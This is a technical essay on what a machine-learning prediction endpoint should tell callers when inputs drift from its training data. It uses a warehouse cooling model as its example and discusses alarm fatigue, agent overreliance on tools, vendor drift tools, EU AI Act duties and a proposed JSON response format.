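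The finding on wrong labels applies best to a prediction endpoint, because Behzad and colleagues observed the same behaviour with predictions, even though their participants got feedback after every case. Pennycook and colleagues' reasoning doesn't depend on politics, so the implied truth effect could plausibly occur with an endpoint, but their experiments with news headlines don't establish this. For news, at least, an automatic source needn't weaken a warning. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compared warnings attributed to AI, fact checkers, a social media platform and its users in an experiment with 2,049 people. All four reduced trust in false information, and the AI's warnings were modestly more effective than the others.

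People may also stop responding to a warning that appears too often, a problem known as alarm fatigue. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* gives a hypothetical example of a nurse on a night shift in an understaffed hospital, where alarms have been going off for hours. The experiments above were too short to show how months of alarms affect a supervisor's attention.

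When harmful shifts are rare, even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms, and supervisors may learn to ignore them. Suppose that 1% of hours have a harmful shift, and that the check catches 90% of those hours but also raises an alarm in 5% of the others. In 1,000 hours it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms are correct.

A stricter threshold might catch only 70% of harmful hours but cut the false-alarm rate to 1%. It would raise 7 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 41% of alarms would be correct. Whether this is better depends on how much harm the two extra missed hours would cause. Endorsements can't solve this problem and may have it too, because people can easily stop reading a message that appears in nearly every hour.

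### Programs with fixed rules

If the operator adds a field that marks the input as outside the training range, the warehouse's control program behaves as before, because it reads only the predicted load. Many programs skip fields they don't recognize, so an operator can add a warning without breaking them, but the warning has no effect until a developer writes a rule for it.

An automated rule might start enough chillers for the upper end of the prediction interval whenever the warning is present. It would respond the same way every time, so alarm fatigue isn't a problem, but false alarms would waste electricity. At a 5% false alarm rate, the warehouse would run extra chillers for about 36 hours a month. The rule would also act on every wrong prediction that came without a warning, with no supervisor to notice that the warehouse is getting warm.

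Software has its own version of the implied truth effect. If the shift check crashes and the endpoint's response omits the warning, software that acts normally unless there is a warning will treat the unchecked input as safe. Software that requires an endorsement before acting normally will switch to the cautious setting instead.

### Language-model agents

An agent is a language model that chooses which tools to call and decides what to do with the results. If an agent ran the warehouse's chillers, it could read a written warning that its developer didn't anticipate, but it might not act on the warning.

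Without a warning, agents tend to accept what a tool returns. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a trained graph neural network as a tool. This kind of model makes predictions about items from their features and the links between them. The agents accepted nearly all of its output. Agents with stronger language models accepted more of it, even where they could have found a better answer themselves. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an agent calling a prediction endpoint.

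*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. It replaced correct tool results with plausible wrong ones. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the wrong results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. They often adopted wrong results on questions they had answered correctly without tools. Some models questioned a result in their written reasoning and even stated the correct answer there.

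*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received tool feedback with matched agents that received none. Reliable feedback helped, but persistently misleading feedback could leave an agent worse off than no feedback.

Part of the problem is that a tool can return the same output for a near-tie between two options as for a confident choice, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. The next component then receives a well-formed value and treats it as more reliable than it is. Adding an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every language model they tested.

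Shi and colleagues also argue that a single confidence score isn't enough, because it doesn't show why a prediction is doubtful or how to respond. In the warehouse, a low score could mean a heat wave or a suspect thermometer, and the agent should start more chillers only for the heat wave. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state, which wouldn't suit a simple cooling model, but their objection to a single score still applies.

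In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, labels describing a source's reliability only partly reduced agents' adoption of wrong web-search results. Prompts telling agents to verify results reduced adoption of wrong results from all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct. Peters and Scharlau's participants may have responded differently because an agent can check a result by other means, whereas a person told to be sceptical is given no way to check it.

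*Proxy Confidence* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. A second, cheaper language model ran alongside an AI agent and estimated whether each of its tool calls was right. On difficult coding tasks, these estimates separated good calls from bad ones with an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. When the agent received the estimate with the tool's result, its success rate rose by about 12 percentage points on one benchmark and 14 on another.

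To check whether agents used the information in the scores, the researchers also gave them random scores. When a mistake produced no visible error, real scores raised the success rate by about 8 points over random ones. A shifted temperature reading also produces no visible error. But the scores concerned mistakes in the agent's own calls, such as a wrong value in a request, and a call to the cooling endpoint can be correct even when the model behind it is out of date.

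These experiments on agents mostly concern searches, code and classification. None tested a warning that a numerical prediction came from an unfamiliar input, so they offer little evidence of how agents would respond to one. The usual measures of a language model's uncertainty don't fill this gap because they leave out the tool's reliability, as *Tools in the Loop* (2025) points out. That paper derives measures that combine the language model's uncertainty with the tool's, which requires an estimate of each.

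An agent may not act on good information. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asked language models for answers and confidence ratings, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The ratings remained informative at every penalty, but the models failed to abstain when their ratings implied that they should. An agent might likewise repeat the endpoint's warning in its report and still start too few chillers. *When the Tool Decides* recommends that developers engineer the choice of when to use a tool instead of expecting stronger models to learn it. In the warehouse, a developer could add a fixed rule that switches the chillers to the cautious setting after a warning, whatever the agent decides.

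## What the endpoint should disclose

### What callers receive today

The warehouse's control program can act on a drift warning only if the endpoint returns it with the prediction. Several commercial systems let the operator look up drift but send little more than a number to the program that requested the prediction.

DataRobot, a company that sells software for building and running models, serves predictions from one address and reports drift at another. *Data drift* documents the drift address, which returns a drift score for each feature, the feature's importance to the model, the number of predictions behind the score and the number of training rows. By default, the score is the PSI over the past seven days. A caller could use most of this, but would have to know that the drift address exists, have access to it and think to check it. DataRobot says it keeps the two separate so that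 monitoring doesn't slow predictions or make them less reliable.

The body of the prediction response contains the predicted value and a row number, plus probabilities if the model is a classifier. The headers give the calculation time in milliseconds and show whether the model was already in memory. Neither shows a caller who sent 25 °C how unusual that reading is.

Other products also separate drift results from predictions. With TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit, the operator uploads the training data as a reference and schedules a drift test. According to TrustyAI's *Data Drift Monitoring*, the test's p-values appear in the operator's monitoring console, while predictions come from a separate address. The endpoint described in Minitab's *Status codes* does return warnings with its predictions, but the common ones are about record-keeping, such as a missing identifier or more than 10,000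 logged rows in a day.

DataRobot also offers optional "humility rules", which check each request as it arrives. DataRobot's *Set up humility rules* explains that the model's owner picks a numeric feature and either sets bounds for it or lets the software calculate them from the training data. When a reading falls outside the bounds, the rule can leave the prediction unchanged, replace it or return an error. If the prediction is left unchanged, the response also includes the rule's identifier and name and shows that it was triggered. The caller doesn't learn which feature was unusual or by how much, unless the owner put that in the rule's name. The documentation describes these details as added when a rule is triggered, so their absence could mean that the input passed or that nobody wrote a rule.

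These rules would miss some bad predictions. Each input rule covers a single feature, so an hour that is both unusually warm and unusually humid can pass if neither value is extreme. A rule that checks whether the prediction itself is outside a normal range can also miss errors. The warehouse's regression tree predicts 52 kW at both 28 °C and 35 °C, so a range that accepts the first prediction also accepts the second, which is 19 kW too low.

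Replacing a prediction can do more harm than leaving it alone. DataRobot lets the owner substitute a minimum, maximum or mean value. If that mean were the average training load, the rule would replace the straight line's prediction of 31 kW at 25 °C with 22.5 kW, which is even further from the 41 kW the warehouse needs. The endpoint should at least show the caller that the prediction was replaced. Dataiku's *Tutorial*, from another maker of such software, describes a scoring tool that returns the original prediction, the final prediction and the name of the rule that changed it.

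The appliedAI Institute's demonstration system goes further and attaches an explanation to every prediction. appliedAI Institute's *Explainability* describes how it works:

1. The server calculates each feature's contribution to the prediction with SHAP, a common way of calculating feature attributions.
2. It stores the input, the prediction and the explanation in a log, and gives the caller a request number.
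3. The caller can later send that number to a second address and receive a chart of the contributions.

The server calculates the explanation at the time of the prediction, so the explanation remains available after the operator has replaced the model. The server needs to calculate a trust explanation then too, because July's drift test results are hard to reconstruct in October. But feature contributions don't reveal a shift. For the warehouse's straight line at 25 °C, the chart would show that temperature raised the prediction by about 8 kW above the average. This correctly describes the model, but warmth has actually raised the load by about 18 kW.

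Sensor networks follow a more useful practice of publishing a quality flag with each reading. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System flags real-time data as "pass", "not evaluated", "suspect or of high interest", "fail" or "missing". "Not evaluated" is a separate value, so users can't mistake an unchecked reading for a good one. The wording of the third flag allows for an odd reading caused by an unusual event rather than a fault. A prediction endpoint could adopt both ideas.

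### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems and distinguishes the provider (here, the endpoint's operator) from the deployer (here, the warehouse). The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions that give the system's expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the system's expected lifetime, and how often it needs maintenance. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe the required input data and the training data.

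Other articles deal with what happens after release. Article 15, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires accuracy to stay consistent throughout the system's lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from deployers, for as long as the system is in use. Article 26, in the version on Springlex (2024), makes deployers responsible for ensuring that input data is relevant and representative, to the extent that they control it. If the warehouse system were high-risk, its operator would have to disclose that the straight line fails in warm weather, and the staff would have to look after the thermometer.

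Article 13 requires instructions for the system, not a warning with each prediction, so an operator could put the required information in a manual. Explanations of individual predictions can still help a provider comply, as the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* argues.

None of these high-risk duties applies as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date generally falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. The dates don't depend on when technical standards appear, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so companies shouldn't count on another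 extension.

The warehouse endpoint is probably not high-risk. The 2026 regulation classifies AI as a high-risk safety component based on its provider's intended purpose, and excludes systems meant only for things like automation or better performance. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples accompanying draft guidelines, treats forecasts of energy demand and consumption as having no direct safety function. An AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network does count as high-risk. A cooling forecast for an ordinary warehouse is much closer to the energy forecasts, so the warehouse would have to obtain any disclosure through its contract with the operator.

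### The fields and the reasons for them

The recipient of a trust explanation has to decide how many chillers to start and whether to call a technician, the operator or nobody. Each field below should help with one of those decisions.

The response should name the shifted feature and give the size of the shift both in the feature's units and in standard deviations. A supervisor can act on "25 °C, against a training average of 15 °C" but can't convert a population stability index (PSI) of 0.93 into kilowatts. The response should also state what the reading is compared with, because a reading can be far from the training data and still be normal for late July. If only a combination of readings is unusual, the response should name the combination.

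**This request or a recent window.** DataRobot's documentation separates rules for individual predictions from drift over time, and either check can raise a warning when the other doesn't. In a warm week, the straight line is still within 3 kW at 15 °C, so a warning about the week alone could lead the supervisor to distrust a good prediction. In the first hot hour of the year, the weekly average hasn't moved yet, so a check on the week alone could miss a bad prediction. The supervisor can use a flag on the request to decide how many chillers to start now, while a flag on the window is a reason to inspect the thermometer or collect new training rows.

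The endpoint should disclose the **start and end dates of the training data** so that warehouse staff can compare them with their maintenance log. It may also give the date the model was last fitted, but never without the other two dates.

The response should give the number of **training rows, in total and near the input**. The total is 1,200, but only about 27 rows are at 25 °C or above. If an input isn't near the edge of the range, or has several features, the operator can count the rows within a set distance of it. The response has to include that distance because the count depends on it. For example, about 26 training rows lie within 1 °C of 25 °C, and about three within 0.1 °C. The response should also give the number of separate days the rows come from, since 27 rows from five afternoons are weaker evidence than 27 rows from 27 afternoons.

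**Sensor calibration date.** The operator usually doesn't have this date, so the caller should be able to send it with the reading, along with any correction the technician made. The endpoint can then check whether the model learned from readings taken before the correction. If the caller sends no date, the endpoint should set the field to "unknown" rather than omit it.

**Latest check against labels.** This field should give the time of the check, the number of labelled hours near the present temperature, and the average signed error in those hours. The straight line's typical spring error of 4 kW would be misleading at 25 °C, where its predictions are 10 kW too low. Without recent labels, the operator can still calculate the error on the most similar training rows. On the 27 hottest training rows, the straight line's predictions were about 14 kW too low on average.

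**Prediction interval and recent coverage.** The endpoint's 90% interval at 25 °C runs from 26 to 36 kW. The endpoint should also report the share of recent loads that fell inside such intervals, ideally at similar temperatures. In a week that averages 20 °C, overall coverage is about 70%, even though the intervals miss every load above 22.6 °C. If no labels have arrived since training, the endpoint should mark the interval as untested under current conditions.

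**Suspected cause.** A cause is more useful with the evidence for it. Labels near the present temperature can help here, because the three main suspects lead to different errors. At a displayed 25 °C, the straight line is:

- 10 kW too low if only the weather has changed, just as it was at 25 °C in spring
- 4 kW too low if the thermometer has started to read 2 °C high, because the air is then at 23 °C
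- 17 kW too low if a new loading door has raised the load to 4 kW per degree

Two faults at once could produce a misleading total, so the field should keep the word "suspected".

The endpoint should suggest an action. It should give the control program a number, such as the load to plan for, and its suggestion to people should include the direction of the likely error.

The endpoint should sometimes refuse to predict. At 35 °C, the straight line predicts little more than half the true load. The hottest training row is at 31 °C, so unless later labels come from around 35 °C, the operator has no evidence for a correction. A refusal can trigger a fallback, such as running every chiller, but the caller has to build that fallback first. The caller also needs to know why the endpoint refused. DataRobot's default message reports only that an error rule was triggered, though the owner can write a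 better one.

The response needs to give every check a status, including "not run". It should also list what no check covers, such as changes to the building, because the model receives only outdoor temperature.

### Which recommendations have experimental support

Nobody appears to have tested all these fields together. The table shows which fields researchers have tested for their effect on recipients and which are supported by argument alone.

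| Recommendation | Support for its effect on recipients |
|---|---|
| Flag unfamiliar inputs and mark familiar ones as checked | Experiments in which people adjusted an algorithm's predictions |
| Give the accuracy for similar cases | One experiment with 272 people, with a small gain |
| Name the inputs the model uses | Experiments in which people had information the algorithm lacked |
| Describe where the model fails | One experiment with 225 people, on classification |
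| Give the size of the shift and its reference | Reasoning |
| Separate the request from the window | Reasoning |
| Give training dates and row counts | Reasoning, from studies of how models age and learn |
| Give the calibration date | Reasoning, from measurements of drifting sensors |
| Report whether the interval still holds | Reasoning, from tests in which coverage fell |
| Give a suspected cause | Reasoning |
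| Suggest a load, or refuse to predict | Reasoning |

The experiments in the first four rows measured people's decisions. For programs, all the recommendations rest on reasoning, although a developer can test a fixed rule on past data before using it.

### The response at 25 °C

Suppose the control program sends a reading of 25 °C at 3 p.m. on 31 July. The past week averaged 20 °C, and a nearby weather station also recorded warmer temperatures than in spring. For 24 hours in total that week, the temperature was within 1.5 °C of this reading, and the measured load in those hours was 7 to 13 kW above the prediction. The operator refitted the line on 30 July but used the old rows.

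```json
{
  "prediction_kw": 31,
  "status": "caution",
  "this_request": {
    "feature": "outdoor_temperature",
    "value_c": 25.0,
    "reference": "training rows: mean 15.0, sd 5.0",
    "sd_from_mean": 2.0,
    "training_rows": 1200,
    "training_rows_this_hot": 27,
    "days_with_such_rows": 5
  },
  "past_168_hours": {
    "mean_c": 20.0,
    "sd_from_training_mean": 1.0,
    "nearby_station": "also warmer"
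  },
  "training_data": {
    "start": "2026-03-20",
    "end": "2026-05-08"
  },
  "sensor_calibrated": "2026-06-01",
  "label_check": {
    "latest_label": "2026-07-31T14:00",
    "similar_hours": 24,
    "mean_error_kw": -10,
    "load_range_implied_kw": [38, 44]
  },
  "interval": {
    "range_kw": [26, 36],
    "target_coverage": 0.90,
    "coverage_past_168_hours": 0.70,
    "hits_in_similar_hours": "0 of 24",
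    "holds": false
  },
  "suspected_cause": "warmer weather than in training",
  "not_checked": ["changes to the building"],
  "suggested_action": {"plan_for_kw": 44}
}
```

The supervisor's screen needs only two sentences:

> The model predicts 31 kW, but at similar temperatures this week the load was 7 to 13 kW higher than predicted, so 44 kW is a safer figure to plan for. The model's training data covers 1,200 hours from March to May, and only 27 of those hours were this hot.

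The 44 kW is the prediction plus the largest recent shortfall. If the present hour is exchangeable with the 24 similar ones, as a conformal interval assumes, the chance of a larger shortfall is 1 in 25. Hours on the same afternoon resemble each other, so the real chance is less certain. The true load at 25 °C is 41 kW, so the warehouse would run slightly more cooling than it needs.

The operator needs labels to get this far. If the warehouse had sent back no loads since May, "label_check" would contain only the error on similar training rows, "holds" would be "untested", and the suggested load would have to be more cautious.

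An operator who knows that the line is 10 kW too low at 25 °C should repair it by adding a bend or the summer rows. Disclosure is still needed during the hours or weeks before the repair, and afterwards at temperatures for which even the repaired model has little data.

### Two shorter messages

If an endpoint returned only "confidence 0.62", the caller would have to guess what the number measures. It might be the probability that the load falls within 5 kW of the prediction, the input's similarity to the training data, or the share of past predictions that were close enough. Each would justify a different response. A probability calculated from spring rows may also no longer be correct in July.

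Even a well-documented score would leave out the direction of the error. The straight line predicts 5 kW too much cooling at 18 °C and 5 kW too little at 22.6 °C, but a score based on the size of the expected error would be the same for both. The supervisor also couldn't tell from a score of 0.62 whether to wait for cooler weather or have someone check the thermometer.

"Retrained yesterday on 1,200 samples" is a more dangerous message because it is true and sounds reassuring. The newest sample is from 8 May, and only 27 were taken at 25 °C or above, but a caller would naturally assume that some are from July. The retraining also didn't change any predictions, because fitting a straight line to the same rows gives the same line. The endpoint would have returned 31 kW the day before as well.

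A low score might make the supervisor hesitate, but would leave them without guidance on what to do next. The retraining message is worse because it would make a careful supervisor less careful.

### Objections

Few recipients need all of the nearly forty lines returned with each prediction, and people who see a long warning every hour will stop reading it. The control program can read the status and the suggested load, the supervisor can read the two sentences, and an engineer can open the rest when something looks wrong. Fields that stay the same between requests, such as the training dates, could move to a linked record. The status and the suggested load should stay with the prediction, because a caller who sees no sign of trouble has no reason to make a second request.

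These disclosures need not slow responses much. The endpoint can quickly count the training rows at 25 °C or above by searching a sorted list. The weekly test can run in the background, and the endpoint can attach the latest stored result and its timestamp. Methods that train many models for each test are too slow to run on every request, but they can run on the same weekly schedule.

The second objection, that disclosure exposes the training data, is stronger. A caller who asks about 25.0 °C and then 25.1 °C learns how many rows lie between the two, and could recover all 1,200 temperatures to the nearest tenth of a degree by stepping through the whole range. This hardly matters for outdoor temperature, since the weather is public. But with a medical model that uses age, postcode and diagnosis, a count of one could reveal that a particular person's record is in the data.

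Broad bands reduce the leak and barely affect honest callers, who would presumably act the same way on 27 rows as on 35. If the endpoint returns only "fewer than 10", "10 to 99" or "100 or more", a caller who steps upwards through the temperatures learns only the two points at which the band changes. With many features, even bands could identify somebody, so an operator with sensitive data may have to drop the local count and return only the status and the error on similar cases. The operator could also add random noise to the counts, but has to use the same noise whenever a request is repeated, or a caller could average it away.

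The hardest objection to answer is that the operator who sells the predictions also writes the warnings. DataRobot lets only a deployment's owners define its humility rules, and an owner who fears losing customers can set the bounds so wide that no rule ever triggers. An operator who fears complaints may instead be tempted to attach a warning to every prediction. In either case, the caller learns very little from the status.

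The best protection is to ask for claims that the caller can check. The warehouse has its own meter, so the staff can count how often the measured load falls inside the interval. They can also combine width and misses in the interval score, a standard measure in forecasting. For a 90% interval it is

score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the load falls outside it

Lower scores are better. If the true load is 41 kW, the interval from 26 to 36 kW scores 10 + 20 × 5 = 110. A range of 0 to 100 kW scores 100, and the range of 38 to 44 kW from recent similar hours scores 6. Over many hours, an operator gets the best average score by giving the range it believes, so a contract that ties part of the fee to this score would penalize both understating uncertainty and routinely giving overly wide ranges.

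Dates and row counts are harder for a caller to check, though a contract can allow an audit. Where labels never arrive, as with many remote sensors, the caller can't check the interval either. Honest disclosure matters most to these callers, who are also the least able to enforce it. A second thermometer or an occasional measured outcome would help them more than any field the operator fills in.
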